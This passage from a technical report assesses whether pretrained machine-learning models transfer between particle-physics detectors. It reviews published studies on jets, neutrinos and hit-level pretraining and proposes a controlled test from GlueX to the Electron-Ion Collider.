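MIT's group called its proposal one of three coordinated FM4NPP projects that would merge for Phase II. Livermore's is almost certainly another. The slides don't identify the third, though they mention collaborators at Stony Brook. The group had also discussed Phase II partnerships with several other laboratories, including Jefferson Lab, and with Google and NVIDIA, either of which could satisfy DOE's requirement to include a company.

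That would be a strong competitor for Fanelli's team, with more people and an established model, but it could also be a good partner. FM4NPP's published results don't cover Cherenkov detectors, which the Electron-Ion Collider will rely on to identify fast kaons, and Fanelli's group has already built models for two of them.

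## Carrying a trained model from one experiment to another

Fanelli hopes that physicists will eventually fine-tune the weights his team trains at GlueX for the Electron-Ion Collider. His group has not yet reported moving weights between experiments, and it trained a separate model for each of its three detectors. Other groups have tried moving weights, with mixed results. Transfer has worked best when ordinary reconstruction had already turned the detector hits into particles, and less well when the model worked directly on the hits.

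Hits are harder to transfer because they mean different things in different detectors. The group's DIRC models store 256 weights for every pixel. Pixel 3,000 is behind a set of mirrors in the GlueX DIRC, but in the hpDIRC it is somewhere else, behind a lens. The team would have to replace the pixel table with a newly trained one and keep only the later layers. Those layers might have learned that a kaon's cone is narrower than a pion's, which is true anywhere, but they might also have learned useless information for the new collider, such as how GlueX's mirrors fold the light.

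Describing each hit by its position in millimetres would solve the numbering problem but not the others. The group's GlueX tracks stop at 6.5 GeV/c and its hpDIRC tracks go up to 10 GeV/c, so a GlueX model's training data would not include the fastest particles. The group also assumed four times as much sensor noise per unit area for the hpDIRC as for GlueX.

### OmniLearned

The most extensive evidence that trained weights can be carried from one experiment to another comes from work on jets. In *OmniLearned*, Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a billion jets, ten times as many as they used for its predecessor. About 125 million were real jets from CMS, and the rest came from simulations of CMS, ATLAS (another CERN experiment) and H1, which recorded electron-proton collisions in Germany. The network has three versions, with about 3 million, 58 million and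 460 million weights.

The network receives each jet as a list of up to 150 particles, with four numbers for each particle: two angles measured from the jet's axis, and the logarithms of its energy and of its momentum perpendicular to the beam. If a dataset gives the particle's type or starting point, the network can use that too. During pretraining, the network learns to classify jets and to turn random noise into realistic jets. The classification covers 200 kinds of jet, labeled using simulation, plus ten classes that identify only the dataset a jet came from.

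Bhimji and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the same network trained from random weights. The table shows how many background jets the network rejects for each one it wrongly accepts, at settings that keep 30% of the top-quark jets or 70% of the bottom-quark jets.

| Task | Version | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark jets against ordinary jets | Small | 2,167 | 2,637 |
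| Top-quark jets against ordinary jets | Medium | 1,861 | 3,208 |
| Bottom-quark jets against light-quark jets | Small | 1,512 | 1,726 |
| Bottom-quark jets against light-quark jets | Medium | 1,772 | 1,853 |
| Bottom-quark jets against tau jets | Small | 409 | 459 |
| Bottom-quark jets against tau jets | Medium | 494 | 493 |

Pretraining improved the medium version by 72% on top quarks. On bottom quarks, where the networks had 168 million labelled ATLAS jets to learn from, it improved the medium version by 5% against light quarks and not at all against taus. The pretrained version still needed less than half as many training steps.

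Bhimji and colleagues also looked for top quarks in real CMS data, where they make up about 0.1% of the jets. The pretrained networks found them, while the networks trained from scratch showed little or no sign of them. This doesn't test transfer to a new detector, because the pretraining data included jets from the same CMS dataset. When the group skipped fine-tuning and used the pretrained classes directly, the larger versions did slightly worse than the small one. The group thinks this was probably because the simulations used in pretraining were imperfect. A large GlueX model could have the same problem if it learned the DIRC simulation's excess of photons too well.

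### From jets to neutrinos

In *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models*, Krzmanc, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) took OmniLearned much further from its original domain. Nachman, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote OmniLearned and the calorimeter paper from Fanelli's group. Their target was MINERvA, a Fermilab experiment that recorded neutrinos striking nuclei such as carbon, iron and lead. A poster by Krzmanc and colleagues compares a billion jets of 100 GeV and up, with about 50 particles each, to 6 million simulated neutrino events of a few GeV, with about ten objects each.

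MINERvA's software had already reduced each event to a list containing at most one muon and two photons, along with other deposits of energy. To match OmniLearned's format, the group measured angles from the neutrino beam instead of a jet's axis. It then set the networks two tasks:

- Estimate the energy of the visible particles other than the muon. Physicists need this because they don't know each neutrino's energy in advance.
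- Recognise events with exactly one charged pion, with at least one charged pion, or with one neutral pion and no charged ones.

The group ran each training four times and compared the main pretrained networks with networks of the same architecture that started from random weights. It also tested ParticleViT, which had been trained only to classify jets, and a small version of BERT, a language model trained on text. The group included BERT to check whether any pretrained transformer would work.

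| Pretrained network | Final accuracy on pions | Final accuracy on energy |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLearned, small | Slightly better than its twin | Better when the neutrino transferred little momentum |
| ParticleViT | Slightly better | Little or no difference |
| BERT | No difference | No benefit |

Both jet models also reached a given error with less computing than their twins. BERT's advantage over its twin was marginal on pions and absent on energy. This is decent evidence that the jet models benefited from having learned something about particles, not merely from starting with trained weights. The evidence would be stronger if the control had used OmniLearned's network instead of BERT's, which has a different design.

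Every network trained on all 6 million events, so the study can't show how the gain depends on the amount of target data. It mainly measures a saving in computing, which could only be small because the slowest of these training runs took about eight hours on one A100 processor, or roughly $16 at $2 an hour. Krzmanc and colleagues suggest that pretraining could be particularly valuable while physicists are commissioning a new detector. That is plausible, but data would be scarce then, so a better test would use a few thousand events.

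### Particles are easier to move than hits

A 2 GeV pion at 10° to the beam has the same description in CMS, MINERvA or the Electron-Ion Collider. OmniLearned receives its input after each experiment's own software has accounted for detector hardware such as wires, pixels and mirrors. The network only has to carry over what it has learned about which particles tend to appear together, and in what directions. Fanelli's model would read the detector hits themselves, so it would have to handle the differences between detectors that OmniLearned avoids.

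*Cross-Detector Transfer Learning with Parnassus* (2026) reports a second success, also with particles. Its fast simulation was pretrained on a million events from ALEPH, at CERN, and fine-tuned on 250,000 from SLD, at SLAC. Both experiments studied Z bosons, so the physics hardly changed between detectors. An identical network trained only on the SLD events spread the directions of charged particles 7.3 times as widely as the reference simulation. Starting from the ALEPH weights cut this to 1.42 times. For jets, the figure fell from 1.73 to 1.15. The gain is large, but a factor of 7.3 is so poor that longer training or better settings might have greatly improved the network trained only on SLD.

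### Pretraining on hits at SLAC

SLAC, a partner in Fanelli's project, has done some of the most relevant work on hits. That work began with liquid-argon chambers, which work like the sPHENIX TPC but are filled with liquid and mostly record neutrinos. According to *Particle Trajectory Representation Learning with Masked Point Modeling* (2025), more than 99% of the cells in such a detector are empty in any one event.

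In *Panda*, Young and Terao (2025) pretrained a network on simulated liquid-argon images without labels. They cut several views out of each image, rotated and distorted them, and gave them to two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, receives large views and assigns every point to one of several thousand categories learned during training. The student receives smaller or partly hidden views and has to assign the same points to the same categories, which requires recognising a piece of track or shower from its shape, whichever way it points.

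Panda then beat the previous best network at labelling points while using a thousandth of the labels. When Young and Terao used all the labels, pretraining added only 0.6% over training the same network from scratch.

A larger group at SLAC, CERN and Tufts has since improved the method, partly with Genesis Mission money. In *Panda Diplomacy*, Young, Jesús-Valls and colleagues (2026) applied one design to four simulated detectors, with separate weights for each. One detector was the sPHENIX chamber, so the results can be compared directly with FM4NPP's. The pretrained network had learned from a million unlabelled sPHENIX collisions, and the group adapted it with LoRA. Both scores below are out of 100.

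| Labelled collisions | Identification, random weights | Identification, pretrained | Track finding, random weights | Track finding, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.2 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 96.6 |
| 10,000 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| 70,000 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 97.6 | 98.4 |

Pretraining on a detector's own hits works, and it helps most when labels are scarce. The table also makes FM4NPP look less impressive. FM4NPP scored 94.5 on track finding with 70,000 labelled collisions, and this network nearly matched that score with 1,000 labelled collisions, starting from random weights.

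### Swapping weights between detectors

Young and colleagues then tried each pretrained network on the other three detectors. The four detectors were the liquid-argon and sPHENIX chambers, a water tank lined with light sensors that record rings of Cherenkov light, and NEXT, a chamber of xenon gas. Each test used 1,000 labelled images. They first froze all of the network except its input layer and some layers that rescale the data. In a second version, they also adapted the network with LoRA. Each cell gives the frozen score, then the LoRA score.

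| Pretrained on | Liquid argon | sPHENIX | Water tank | NEXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid argon | 96.0, 97.2 | 88.0, 90.4 | 35.5, 41.5 | 2.53, 4.16 |
| sPHENIX | 93.7, 96.6 | 96.2, 96.9 | 35.8, 40.8 | 2.34, 4.28 |
| Water tank | 89.5, 95.5 | 82.2, 92.9 | 42.5, 45.6 | 2.31, 3.31 |
| NEXT | 91.2, 95.9 | 84.0, 91.8 | 37.2, 42.4 | 5.53, 5.00 |
| Nothing, all weights trained | 96.8 | 94.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
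| Earlier method | 87.3 | 69.3 | 33.9 | 3.21 |

The group reports that, on three of the four detectors, frozen weights from elsewhere recover 83–98% of the score achieved with the detector's own weights. These percentages make the results look better than they are. On sPHENIX, the score drops from 96.2 with the detector's own weights to 88.0 with frozen ones, which keeps 91% of the score but about triples the shortfall from a perfect 100.

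The imported weights beat every earlier method on those three detectors. But the same network scored higher when trained from random weights on the same 1,000 labels, in both cases where the group reports that comparison. It scored 96.8 on liquid argon, against 96.6 for the best imported weights, and 94.3 on sPHENIX, against 92.9.

The comparison is inconclusive because it favors random weights. The group trained all of the random weights but froze the imported ones or adjusted them only through LoRA. Full fine-tuning might have put the imported weights ahead. Each score also comes from a single training run, so a gap of 0.2 means very little.

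Transfer failed most clearly on NEXT, which looks for a rare decay that releases two electrons, against a background of single electrons. The score is the share of signal kept divided by the square root of the share of background kept, so keeping half the signal and 1% of the background gives 0.5/√0.01 = 5. With frozen weights from liquid argon, the score falls from 5.53 to 2.53, equivalent to keeping nearly five times as much background for the same signal. All three sets of imported weights did worse than a simple cut on the energy at the ends of the track until the group adapted them with LoRA.

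The water tank is the best stand-in for a DIRC, since both record Cherenkov light on sensors in fixed positions. Frozen weights trained on the other detectors performed only slightly better on the tank than the standard software. Even with LoRA, they reached only 89–93% of the performance of weights trained on the tank's own data. Young and colleagues also found pretraining harder on this kind of detector.

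The imported weights sometimes help, but it is unclear what they contribute. With LoRA, the best imported weights for sPHENIX came from the water tank rather than the liquid-argon chamber, even though the chamber works much more like sPHENIX. If the network were reusing what it had learned about tracks, the liquid-argon weights would likely have worked better. The group suggests that only general methods may transfer, such as combining nearby and distant points, but leaves the question open. A frozen network with random weights would have been a useful comparison to include in the table.

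Cufino, Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues (2026) come closer to Fanelli's plan for several detectors in *Towards foundation-style models for energy-frontier heterogeneous neutrino detectors*. They worked with FASERCal, a proposed neutrino detector at CERN that combines a finely divided 3D calorimeter with other calorimeters and a muon detector. Young and colleagues cite this work as an example of pretraining on several subdetectors at once, and of transfer between detectors with full fine-tuning. The transfer tasks concerned whole events, so they don't show whether the weights would help sort individual hits.

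### A fair test from GlueX to the Electron-Ion Collider

Fanelli's group could run a good first test now, because it has simulated tracks and working models for both the GlueX DIRC and the hpDIRC. The group would pretrain a model on GlueX tracks, replace its pixel and time tables, and fine-tune all the weights to tell pions from kaons in the hpDIRC. A second model with the same architecture and the same new tables would start from random weights throughout, so the two would differ only in whether their other layers had been pretrained on GlueX.

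The number of labelled hpDIRC tracks should range from about 100 to a million, increasing tenfold each time. Two starting points, five sizes and five repeats with different samples make 50 training runs. Buss and colleagues used a similar design in their calorimeter study. They kept one calorimeter, ALLEGRO, out of the pretraining data, then compared pretrained and random weights on it at several sample sizes, with the same amount of training for both. They also tried pretraining on only 100,000 showers, 2.5% of one of their pretraining sets, to find out how much pretraining data the method needs. The GlueX test should also vary the amount of pretraining data.

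Equal tuning matters at least as much as equal data. Young and colleagues took FM4NPP's published weights and raised its track-finding score with 1,000 labels from 70.9 to 91.4, mostly by changing how they turned the network's output into tracks. That gain is larger than almost any effect of pretraining in their tables. If the team tries 20 learning rates for the pretrained model, it should try 20 for the twin. It should also train both until they stop improving. Pretrained networks usually learn faster, so stopping early would make a difference in speed look like a difference in accuracy.

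A third arm would test whether the benefit comes from physics the network learned in pretraining. The team could pretrain the same network on GlueX tracks with the pixel numbers shuffled separately in each track, which destroys the ring patterns but keeps the number of hits. If those weights help just as much, the benefit does not come from anything the network learned about Cherenkov light.

The main score should be the AUC at the difficult momenta near 6 GeV/c. The team could then report how much starting from the old weights reduces the number of labels needed, and compare that with the fourfold reduction that MIT's group set as a target for FM4NPP.

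But even a fourfold saving might not be worth much, because the group already has about 10 million labelled hpDIRC tracks and can simulate more. Pretraining directly on the new detector is also cheap. Young and colleagues needed at most 455 A100-hours per detector, or about $900 at $2 an hour. In their tests with frozen weights, a model pretrained on the same detector always did better than one pretrained on another. The realistic alternative to GlueX weights is therefore a model pretrained on simulations of the Electron-Ion Collider.

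GlueX weights would be most useful if they helped where the simulation is wrong. The team could test this before the collider exists by making a second hpDIRC simulation, with a third fewer photons and slightly misaligned optics, and treating a few thousand of its tracks as the first real data. It would then fine-tune two models on those tracks, one pretrained on the original hpDIRC simulation alone and the other on that simulation plus recorded GlueX collisions. If the second model does better, pretraining on GlueX data is worthwhile for the new collider.
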